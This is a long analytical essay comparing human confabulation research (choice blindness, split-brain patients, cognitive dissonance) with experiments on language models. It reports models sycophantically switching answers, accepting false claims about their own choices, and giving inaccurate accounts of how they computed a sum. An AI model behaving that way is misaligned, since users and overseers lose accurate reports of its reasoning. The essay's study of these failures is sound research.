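If attitudes really do change, some participants may be right about what they now prefer. Suppose a woman points to face A, receives face B and says she likes B's eyes. She may still prefer A and be mistaken about which face she chose. Or the swap may have led her to prefer B, in which case she is wrong only in thinking she preferred it all along. The first possibility is a failure of self-knowledge, but the second looks more like an unstable preference, which is common for things like jam and faces and not usually considered a delusion.

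One way to separate these is to offer her the same pair again. Strandberg and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments became more likely to choose the option they had been falsely credited with choosing. That favours a real change, though perhaps a short-lived one. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) tested preferences for faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. They found a shift soon after the swap but, according to Strandberg and colleagues, none a week later.

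Another experiment points the other way. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then showed them three of their ratings altered by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed about 41% of the alterations. But when the researchers revealed that some ratings had been false and asked for the originals, people gave the false rating as their own in only 3% of cases, so the alteration had evidently not erased their memory of the original. This suggests that many people go along with a false rating without adopting it for long, though it doesn't rule out a change of mind, since someone can remember an opinion they no longer hold.

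Probably both happen, but nobody has measured how often each does. The distinction matters less for self-explanation than it seems, because the experimenter asks why the participant *chose* this face, and she didn't choose it. If she has since come to prefer it, her reasons may truthfully describe what she likes about it now, but they don't explain her original choice. They also leave out the swap that changed her mind.

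### Noticing without saying so

A participant who notices a swap may keep quiet because the experimenter seems to be in charge, the mistake might be their own, or objecting over a photograph feels awkward. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer. After eight of these choices, the computer displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds before prompting them to explain their choice.

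Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Once the researchers explained the trick, participants looked through all the pairs and picked out 84% of the swapped ones, with few false alarms. The ten people who had never objected during the experiment still identified nearly seven of the eight swaps on average. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway.

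The memory test alone is not conclusive, because someone who remembers choosing the beach can work out afterwards that the picture of the forest must have been a swap, without having noticed at the time. But pupils were also wider after swaps than after ordinary trials, including swaps that people had let pass without comment. A second experiment, with black-and-white faces and 23 participants, also found wider pupils and unreported detections. A wider pupil does not prove that someone consciously thought "that's the wrong picture", but the pupil measurements and the participants' own reports together are strong evidence that people noticed some swaps without saying so.

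It is less clear how far this undermines the older studies. Grassi and colleagues made noticing easier by using more swaps and giving people five seconds to look before they spoke. In the 2005 study, participants spontaneously reported only 13% of the swaps, and the trick left them holding a physical card that they had just seen the experimenter pass to them. It would be a mistake to assume that most of them had secretly noticed, but some probably had. A person who knowingly gives reasons for the wrong picture is not confabulating, and is more like Swati, Bortolotti's shopper who took a question about causes as a request for good reasons.

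### Swapped answers among people who rate chatbots

Developers train chatbots partly on human choices between pairs of replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It therefore matters whether raters know what they prefer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers each read 20 pairs of chatbot replies and pick the better reply in each pair. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected reply on the next page, under a heading that labeled it as the worker's choice, and asked the worker to justify choosing it.

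Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of their swaps. One worker had picked a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed a reply saying that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

Although 91% of the swaps went undetected, Wu's breakdown of the justifications shows clear confabulation in only 42 of the 200 (21%). In those 42, the worker drew on the content of the swapped reply, as in the Lucifer case. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match with either reply ("Good response. I like it"). In the other 69 undetected swaps, the justification fitted the reply that the worker had originally chosen. Wu takes these as a sign of implicit detection, but the workers may have written down why they had picked the first reply without rereading the page, in which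 case their explanations could be accurate. Nine workers who had never objected also described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some had noticed more than they let on.

Wu also randomly reversed some of the preference labels used to train reward models, the programs that score replies during a chatbot's training. With 30% of the labels reversed, one model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 4.5 percentage points, although it preferred the better reply by a much smaller margin. This is a useful warning about bad labels, but it is only loosely connected with choice blindness. In the human experiment, the swap came after the worker had clicked on a reply, so a company that recorded the click would have had the right label.

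### Telling a model that it preferred the other reply

If human raters are unreliable, developers might use language models to judge replies instead. Wu therefore gave 200 pairs of replies to 15 models from eight companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. After the model chose a reply, the user calmly credited it with preferring the other one and asked it to elaborate. In a control condition, the user's message had the same wording but named the reply the model had chosen. In a third condition, the user named the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Wu also repeated the calm false attribution after models had given only the label of their choice, without reasons.

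| What the model wrote first | What the user then did | How often models accepted the other reply |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and reasons | Calmly misstated the choice | At most 1.5% for nine models; 4.1% to 33.0% for six |
| Choice and reasons | Urged the model to reconsider | Median of 91.4% across 13 models |
| Label only | Calmly misstated the choice | Significantly more often than with reasons for four of 15 models; less often for one |

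When a model accepted the false statement, its explanation could closely resemble the human reports. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first criticised Response A as "unhelpful and repetitive" and picked B. When the user said it had preferred A, it praised A as "focused, clear, and relevant" and called B confusing. It did this in only one of 100 trials and corrected the user in the other 99.

The 91.4% figure is evidence of sycophancy rather than choice blindness, because a user who says "I think you should reconsider" hides nothing, and a model that then switches has openly changed its answer. In these results, sycophancy is much more common than accepting a false account of the earlier choice. Wu left out two models because a coding error had mixed the pressure to reconsider with a false statement about the choice. Some of the switches may have been reasonable, since many of the pairs were close,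 and the human workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

Sycophancy may also explain some of the acceptances in the calm condition. A model might detect that the user is mistaken about its reply and accept the mistake anyway, much as Grassi's silent participants did. Reasoning text could help distinguish sycophancy from a failure to detect the mistake, roughly as pupil size did for people, because a model that detected the mistake might mention it before answering. Wu removed the reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, so the results can't show which explanation is correct.

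Wu reports that models were more likely to accept the false statement when their first preference had been weak. That would match the human results, in which people were more likely to correct altered political answers if they had been confident in the originals. But Wu counted a model's preference as strong if it agreed with the human label and weak if it didn't. This measures agreement with people and is weak evidence of how firmly the model preferred one reply.

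### What removing the reasons did

Without their earlier reasoning, only four of the 15 models in Wu's study became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. Six corrected the user almost every time, whether or not they had given reasons. Yet Wu presents the effect as general, writing in the abstract that models detect the false statement by shallow text matching and that blindness rises from near zero to over 50% without their earlier reasoning. That description fits DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but not most of the other models.

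The label-only condition also left the record of the choice in place. If a model had answered "B", that "B" was still in its context window when the user said that it had preferred A. Wu suggests that the six reliable models reread the two replies, but they may have just read the label. DeepSeek-R1's behaviour is harder to explain, since in half the trials it accepted a statement that its own last message contradicted. Perhaps a bare letter influences the model less than a paragraph of argument does, or perhaps the model agrees with the user more readily when it has given no argument of its own to contradict. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

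The comparison with people is much weaker than the shared name suggests, because Wu's models could read a record of their choice. Participants in the face experiment had only their memory to compare with the card in their hand. A model that corrects the false statement shows only that it can read this record, which any other reader could do too. So the nine models that almost never accepted the false statement give no evidence of privileged access. The models that did accept it failed at an easier task than the human one, which makes deference a more plausible explanation for them than for the human participants.

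A closer match would leave the user's message alone and change the model's "B" to "A" in the transcript before asking for reasons. Even then, the cases would differ in an important way, because Sagana's participants still had their original ratings in memory, whereas a model that processes an edited transcript from the beginning keeps no trace of its original answer. It could object only if it compared the two replies again and preferred B. Lindsey's test of whether a model had meant an inserted word uses a falsified transcript of this kind.

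There is some reason to expect models to defend a forged answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that a model was less willing to change its mind when it could see its earlier answer. This reluctance disappeared when they told it that the visible answer came from a different model. It then changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model apparently stuck to an answer because of a belief, or something like it, that the answer was its own. If a forged answer had the same effect, the model would resemble Strandberg's participants, who moved towards opinions they had never expressed once they took them to be theirs. There seems to be no published test of this that swaps a model's choice, and no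 repeat of Wu's experiment on newer models. Several of the 15 models Wu tested were small or already dated at the time, so their acceptance rates are a poor guide to current systems.

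## Split-brain patients and models that misdescribe their own arithmetic

People who miss a swapped photograph once knew which face they chose, and some still remember it. But a few split-brain patients have explained choices whose cause never reached the hemisphere that speaks. The experimenter controlled what information reached that hemisphere, so no statistics are needed to show that the explanation was ungrounded. Researchers can now test language models' explanations in a similar way by tracing or changing the activations behind an answer.

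### The operation and the snow scene

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. People who have had this operation, often called split-brain patients, mostly behave normally and report feeling unchanged. The effects become obvious only when an experimenter gives information to only one hemisphere.

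LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, explain how the psychologist Michael Gazzaniga showed a picture to only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere receives what lies on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. Covering one eye doesn't isolate a hemisphere, because each eye sends information to both. Gazzaniga therefore flashed a picture on one side of a screen for about a quarter of a second, before the patient's eyes could move to it. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak, and each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand. A patient could not name a picture flashed on the left but could point to a matching object with the left hand.

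In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this method with a patient known as P.S. They flashed a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, then asked P.S. to pick related pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. In MPR News' *The roots of consciousness* (2017), Gazzaniga recalls that when he asked why, P.S. said the claw belonged with the chicken and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

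Half of this explanation is faithful. P.S.'s speaking hemisphere had seen the claw, so he was right about why he chose the chicken. It had not seen the snow, which was the real reason he chose the shovel. He could have said "I don't know", as *Creative brains* points out. Instead he began with "Oh, that's simple", according to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, and gave the true reason and the false one together.

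Unusually, P.S. could also read with his right hemisphere. When the experimenters flashed the words "stand up" on the left, he stood up. Asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

Another of Gazzaniga's patients, V.P., misidentified the cause of an emotion. Her right hemisphere saw a film in which one person threw another into a fire. She said she had seen little more than a flash, but she felt scared and didn't know why. She suggested that she might not like the room, or that Gazzaniga might be making her nervous. She was much less sure of her explanations than P.S. had been.

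### The interpreter hypothesis

Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that produces an explanation for whatever information reaches it, including the person's own behaviour. *Creative brains* describes it as having to make connections, even premature and flawed ones, because it cannot tolerate uncertainty. LeDoux and colleagues add that people are uncomfortable when they find their body doing something they didn't start, and that a reason removes the discomfort. They also report the proposal that such stories help people feel that they have a single mind.

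Gazzaniga applies the idea to everyone ("we do that all day long!"). *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* places healthy people's interpreter mainly in the lower front part of the left hemisphere and some deeper structures nearby.

The trials with P.S. show that a person can produce a fluent, confident explanation without access to the cause. They are much weaker evidence that the left hemisphere is compelled to produce one. LeDoux and colleagues write that the left hemisphere "routinely" told such stories, but they don't report how often P.S. admitted that he didn't know. Another patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. His comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it, but a person can lack that insight without inventing a reason.

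The tone and wording of the question may also have encouraged P.S. to tell a story. Gazzaniga says that he asked it "sort of confrontationally", and "why did you point to the shovel?" can mean "how does the shovel fit?" If P.S. took it that way, he was doing what Swati did when she gave a good reason for buying stockings. His answer about stretching is harder to explain this way, because he made a claim about the cause when he said he had needed to stretch.

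The number of patients is small, and P.S. was exceptional even among them. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga describe him in *A Divided Mind* as the first split-brain patient with extensive language skills in both hemispheres. Written commands work only if the hemisphere that sees them can read, so most of the other patients could not have taken that test. His answers are still real, but they are a narrow basis for a theory about everyone.

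### What later split-brain research disputes

The psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues have challenged the idea that the operation leaves two separate minds. Pinto later joined researchers with other views, including Michael Corballis and Steven Hillyard, to review what they agreed on. Their paper, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis et al., 2020), reports that patients can tell that something has appeared anywhere in view, and where, whether they answer in words or with either hand. Most cannot say whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same, but they can judge whether two lines on opposite sides would join up.

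When early patients said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may therefore have meant that they couldn't identify what was there. In a 2017 study by Pinto's group, the patient matched pictures better on the left and matched pictures to words better on the right. Whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or his voice made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of the shovel experiment, in which each hand's response reflects what one hemisphere saw.

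The review offers several explanations for the remaining unity. Deeper connections between the hemispheres survive the operation, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. The hemispheres may also cue each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. If so, the patient partly learns what he has seen by monitoring his own body, as an attentive outsider might.

Researchers still disagree about whether these patients have one mind or two. *Visual integration across fixation*, a 2023 study of one patient by Pinto and colleagues, found that he no longer combined information from the two sides of his visual field automatically but could do so deliberately. They conclude that his conscious mind was still unified. He was unaware that the automatic process had failed, so his self-knowledge was incomplete even if his mind was unified.

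The newest evidence supports part of the older view. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), including Gazzaniga, gave four patients simple tests such as naming an object held in one hand while blindfolded. Three patients with a complete cut showed the classic failures on tasks that required information to cross between hemispheres. The fourth, who still had about one centimetre of the corpus callosum, showed none when tested about six years after surgery. A complete cut isolates information, but a small remnant can apparently make up for the rest, so claims about what a patient's speaking hemisphere could know need support from a brain scan. No patient had to explain a choice in these tests.

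The argument over one mind or two matters less for self-explanation than it might seem, because P.S.'s explanation would be ungrounded either way. He could have had a single mind and known that something had appeared on the left, and still have been unable to describe the snow.

The hypothesis is harder to extend to healthy people. With an intact corpus callosum, information about the snow scene would have reached P.S.'s speaking hemisphere, and he would presumably have mentioned it. His case shows what a person may say without access to the cause, but not how often healthy people lack that access. The stocking and photograph experiments show that they sometimes do, but explaining those results doesn't require a special system in the left hemisphere. Nisbett and Wilson's proposal, that people pick a plausible cause from shared theories, explains P.S.'s answer about the shovel roughly as well.

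### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a language model's explanation directly with the process it is supposed to describe. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this for a simple sum. They broke down the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku into "features", patterns that respond to something recognisable such as a number ending in 6, and traced how these features influenced one another as the model worked out the answer.

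Asked for 36 + 59, the model used parallel routes:

1. **Rough size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
2. **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. **Combination.** The numbers ending in 5 around there are 85, 95 and 105. Of these, 95 is the closest to 92, and the model answered "95".

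Children learn at school to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1 to the tens column. The model's method needs no carrying because the rough sum already covers both columns. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, "carried the 1, then added the tens".

The researchers attribute this mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many descriptions of the school method, so it can reproduce that description whatever method it uses itself. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar account of people, arguing that they drew on shared theories to explain their choice of stockings.

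Other models don't seem to carry either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of helix and add by manipulating it with what they call the "Clock" algorithm. For example, on a dial with ten hours, starting at 6 and moving forward 9 takes you to 5, the last digit of 15, without any carrying.

The exchange supports only limited conclusions. It is a single example, so it doesn't show how often false explanations occur. The model had been told to answer in one word, so it had no written reasoning to report later. "How did you get that?" could also be a request for a method the user can follow, in which case the reply was a good one. Tracing simplifies what happens inside a model, so it may have missed something.

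The evidence for the last-digit route is fairly strong because the researchers also tested it by intervention. The same features helped the model predict the year 1995 in a citation, apparently by adding the journal's volume number, 36, to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. If a model uses this route, the explanation that it carried the one at least leaves out most of what it did. If that explanation is supposed to report the model's own computation, it also includes a step that the tracing didn't find.

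The model resembles P.S. in that whatever produced the explanation did not use the process that produced the answer. But P.S. could not have done better, because surgeons had cut the connection between his brain hemispheres. The model can use much of what it computed earlier when it generates later tokens, but it may never have learned to put that information into words.

### Injecting a concept into a model

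Lindsey tested whether models can ever report such information. The experiment reverses the arithmetic case, since the researcher plants a known internal state and then looks for it in the report:

1. Record the model's activations for "Tell me about bread", then subtract the average for many other words. What remains is a pattern that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
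3. On those trials, add the pattern while the model processes the question and writes its answer.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before using the word for the injected concept, and then named the concept. A model that had already written the word could have inferred the injection from its own reply. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and Opus 4 did about as well. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one.

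Lindsey tested two other explanations for Opus 4.1's reports of injections. The first was that an injection makes the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not start agreeing. The second was that the model said yes so that it could talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

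Most trials failed, some in odd ways. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

Even the successful answers went beyond the evidence. When "algorithms" was injected, Opus 4.1 compared the experience to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. Lindsey warns that only the detection and the name can be checked, and the rest may be confabulated. Such a reply can mix grounded and ungrounded claims in the same confident tone, as P.S.'s explanation of the chicken and the shovel did.

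In the "bread" test, Lindsey asked a model for whatever word came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its reply with a planted word. The model usually disowned the planted word unless Lindsey had injected the matching concept earlier.

A model could disown the word without introspecting, by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely response. But across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching concept reduced disavowals more than injecting an unrelated concept did. Injecting it only after the planted word had no such effect. These results are evidence of introspection because they show that the model's answer partly depended on its activations from before the word appeared.

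When Opus 4.1 accepted a word as its own, it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case it backed away from its reason as too strange. This is the closest machine counterpart to P.S. standing up, because in both cases an experimenter produced the behaviour and the subject claimed and explained it. But the model had some grounds for claiming the word, since the concept was in its activations, whereas P.S.'s speaking hemisphere had no sign of an intention to stand.

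### Noticing an injection without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. They found that the models often detected an injection without naming the right concept. Across the injection locations they tested, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in at most 53.9% of usable answers and named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

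Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. If the models detected the concept vaguely, one would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people.

The timing of the answers also suggests that the models were guessing. Wrong names appeared after about 12 words and right ones after roughly 15 to 43, depending on where the concept was injected. The injection continued while the model wrote, making the concept's name steadily more likely to come up, so right answers may result more from this effect than from the model recognizing the concept. In a test run only on Qwen, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began. Detection hardly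 changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.

That last result holds only for injections in the middle and later layers. In the earlier layers, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Some information about the concept must have survived in the stored activations and influenced the reply, even if the model didn't identify it as an injected thought. "Content-agnostic" is a fair description of most of the results, but probably not all.

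A yes doesn't always mean that the model detected an injection, either. With one setting, Qwen also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so an inclination to say yes can't explain all of its reports. But at many layers it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection, so results from those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

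In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in the text, or nowhere, and asked three smaller models to say where, rather than asking a yes-or-no question. On average the models chose the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, while guessing would give at most 10%. This is strong evidence that the models were not merely inclined to agree, though the researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. One model also reported a position in 37% of the trials with no injection.

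### Why models miss most injections

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Google's Gemma3-27B. They found features, which they call "gates", that make the model answer "No" by default. An injected concept activates many other features ("evidence carriers"), each a weak sign that something is unusual. Together these turn the gates down, so the model can answer "Yes".

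To test this, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but reset the main gates to their normal level. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they also made the model begin its reply as though it had detected something, so that it had to name a concept, resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and naming therefore depend on largely different parts of the model, so it can get one right and the other wrong.

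The default "No" seems to come from training. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the original version and a version trained on example replies both reported injections whether or not there were any. OLMo learned to tell the difference only after training on pairs of replies, one marked as better. But the same stage of training also teaches models to refuse requests and to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the activation pattern behind refusals from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. A model that denies noticing anything may therefore still have registered the injection, somewhat as people's pupils widened at a swapped photograph they didn't mention.

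Zou and colleagues also found that separate parts of a model determine whether it reports an injection and where it says the injection occurred. They traced both to small groups of attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. However, Macar and colleagues found that disabling whole layers of attention barely affected detection. The two groups used different tasks and mostly different models, so there may be no single mechanism.

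### Where the patients and the models differ

V.P. and Qwen were both right that something had happened but wrong about different details. V.P. recognised her state as fear, not joy or hunger, but misidentified its cause. The experimenter had already told Qwen the cause of its state, and Qwen could report an injected thought, but it misidentified the content as "apple".

V.P. and Qwen also made different kinds of guesses. V.P. looked for a plausible cause of her fear and settled on the room or the man asking questions. Qwen's guess, "apple", doesn't explain anything and is roughly what it says when asked to name a word, a request it answers with "apple" 97% of the time. The reasons Opus 4.1 invented for saying "bread" are more like V.P.'s, because they are at least attempts to connect the word to the situation.

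A film of a fire is also a normal cause of fear, and V.P.'s right hemisphere responded to it normally. An injected pattern is unlike anything that occurs in a model's ordinary use, and detecting it may take only a general sensitivity to disturbance. Such detection would still be introspection by Lindsey's definition if the report depends on the disturbance through the model's internal processing. But this sensitivity would be little help to a user who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application, because the cause there is one ordinary influence among many.

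## Inferring attitudes from one's own behaviour

V.P. could feel that she was afraid but had to guess why, so she looked for a cause in the room. In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often discover their own attitudes in a similar way, by considering what they have done and in what circumstances. Someone asked whether she likes jazz may think, "I suppose I must, I keep going to concerts." A friend who knew her habits could give the same answer. Bem called this self-perception. An attitude reported this way can be sincere and correct, but it requires neither introspection nor privileged access. The inference goes wrong when something else explains the behaviour, for example if she goes to concerts only because her husband plays the trumpet.

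Bem offered the theory as an alternative to cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger had proposed in the 1950s. Festinger thought that people feel discomfort when related thoughts conflict, and that the discomfort pushes them to remove the conflict. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* gives the example of someone who strongly disapproves of the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner. She could stop eating the pork or decide that the meat industry isn't so bad.

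### One experiment and two explanations

Both theories tried to explain the same experiment, known as induced compliance. An experimenter gets people to argue against their own view, usually in a short essay, and then asks what they think. They tend to agree with the essay more than before. In early versions, the experimenter paid people either a little or a lot, and those who received little changed their minds more. Later experimenters instead varied whether people had a choice. They reminded one group that writing was voluntary and told the other to write, and the group with a choice usually changed their views more.

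Suppose a student who opposes higher tuition fees writes an essay in favour of them. According to Festinger's theory, if she agreed to it freely, without an order or a large payment to excuse the contradiction, she feels uncomfortable and relieves the feeling by becoming less opposed to the fees. According to Bem's theory, she notices that she argued for higher fees though nobody made her, and concludes that she can't be so strongly against them. She needn't feel any discomfort to reach this conclusion. If someone had ordered her to write the essay, she, like an onlooker, could have inferred little from it about her own view.

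Both theories predict that choice matters, so finding a choice effect doesn't show which is right. They differ over discomfort. Festinger's theory predicts that the student will feel uneasy and that her attitude will change less if she blames the unease on something else, while Bem's gives unease no role. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* describes a later compromise, in which self-perception explains cases where people's attitudes are vague and dissonance explains cases where they clearly contradict themselves.

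A third explanation is self-persuasion. The student may have thought of good arguments for higher fees and been persuaded by them. This requires neither discomfort nor an inference from her behaviour, and if it is right, she can truthfully give those arguments as her reasons. On the other two theories, citing only those arguments would leave out what changed her mind.

### What 39 laboratories found

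The classic studies were very small. In one from 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had 30 students, ten in each of three groups, write about banning alcohol on campus. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study in modified form with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most of the universities, students read that a committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and wanted arguments in favour. Before they began writing, the experimenter told one group to go ahead. The experimenter reminded a second group that it was "completely up to you", asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. A third group, also given a choice, suggested other topics for the committee to look at.

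| Group | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since an earlier survey | Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay against own view, with choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Essay against own view, no choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Neutral essay, with choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores typically spread around the average:

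*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Support differed by 0.46 points between the first and third groups (2.60 − 2.14). The standard deviation was about 1.77, so this was a small effect (*d* = 0.26). For the two groups that argued against their own view, *d* was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Croyle and Cooper's *d* had been 2.40.

The essay changed attitudes slightly, and choice made no detectable difference. The students still firmly opposed higher fees, ending at about 2.6 on a nine-point scale. About half of their one-point change also appeared in students who had written about something else, so the essay cannot have caused that half.

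The students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted and uncomfortable than the others. Vaidis and colleagues argue that this contradicts self-perception theory, which involves no such feelings. That seems too strong, because writing the essay could have made students uncomfortable without the discomfort changing their minds. Among students given a choice, those who reported more discomfort supported the policy less, which would be surprising if discomfort caused the change in attitude. But students rated their feelings only after reporting their attitudes, and those who had come to support the policy may have remembered the writing as easier than it was.

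The lack of a choice effect is a problem for Bem's theory as well as Festinger's, since a sensible observer would discount an essay that the student was told to write. Self-persuasion fits the results most simply, because students in both essay groups had to think of arguments for the policy, and both groups' attitudes changed by about the same amount. But the experiment did not test that explanation directly. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they may not be able to rule it out, but point out that it doesn't require the sense of conflict that the students reported.

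### The dispute over choice

Critics replied that the students without a choice had felt too free to decline. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones noted that the group's average rating of this freedom, 4.44, was near the middle of the scale. If these students felt moderately free, they too may have experienced dissonance and changed their attitudes because of it. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, who had worked on the replication, accept that the rating was higher than in most earlier studies. But they found nine studies that were counted as support for the theory even though the group without a choice had felt freer than in the replication.

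Another group of critics, Pauer and colleagues, reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued against their own view, those who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. These students had not been randomly assigned to feel free, so the resemblance to the classic effect may have another explanation. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with strong opinions may both change less and feel less free when asked to argue the other side. Among students who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer had changed less, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

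Some objections to the replication concerned the pandemic or the length of the essays. Sleegers and colleagues ask whether anyone would have raised these if the replication had succeeded. The question is fair, but it doesn't make the objections false. The older evidence doesn't settle the dispute either, because most of the earlier studies that Sleegers and colleagues list had fewer than 25 people per condition, and none were preregistered.

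The replication tested only one of several standard experiments, so it doesn't refute dissonance theory, as its organisers acknowledge. A stricter order might still reveal an effect of choice. But reminding students that they were free made them feel considerably freer (*d* = 0.77) and had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Describing the choice effect as an established fact now overstates the evidence.

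### GPT-4o writes about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried induced compliance on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model. Their first study used 150 separate conversations. The model wrote about 600 words in favour of Vladimir Putin in 50 of them, against him in another 50, and on the normal distribution in the rest. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked four questions, such as how good a leader Putin was on a scale from 1 to 7. They told the model to give its "true perceptions" and not to base its answers on the earlier task. It still rated Putin higher after praising him and lower after criticising him.

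The second study used 900 conversations, 150 for each combination of essay and instruction. In half of them, the researchers told the model it could "freely choose" which side to take, but mentioned that they already had enough essays on one side and needed the other. In the other half, they told it that it "must" write a particular essay and added "I insist". The results below are in standardised units, where 0 is the average of all the conversations.

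| Essay | Average rating of Putin without choice | Average rating of Putin with choice |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| On the normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

With a choice, ratings after the essays praising and criticising Putin differed by 2.32 units. The standard deviation within those groups was about 0.56, so *d* was 4.18. Without a choice, the difference was 1.76 units and *d* was 3.23. Compared with ratings after the essays on the normal distribution, choice strengthened the effects of praise and criticism about equally, by about 0.29 and 0.27 units respectively.

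The effect sizes of 3.23 and 4.18 can be compared with each other, but not sensibly with the 0.26 from the 39 laboratories. Lehr and colleagues call their effects enormous and note that they are far larger than any in human research, but this comparison is misleading because the standard deviations measure different things. In a human study, the standard deviation reflects how much thousands of people differ in their politics, income and temperament, whereas here it reflects how much one model's answers vary when it is asked the same thing repeatedly. Dividing by a small standard deviation gives a large *d* even if the ratings move only modestly.

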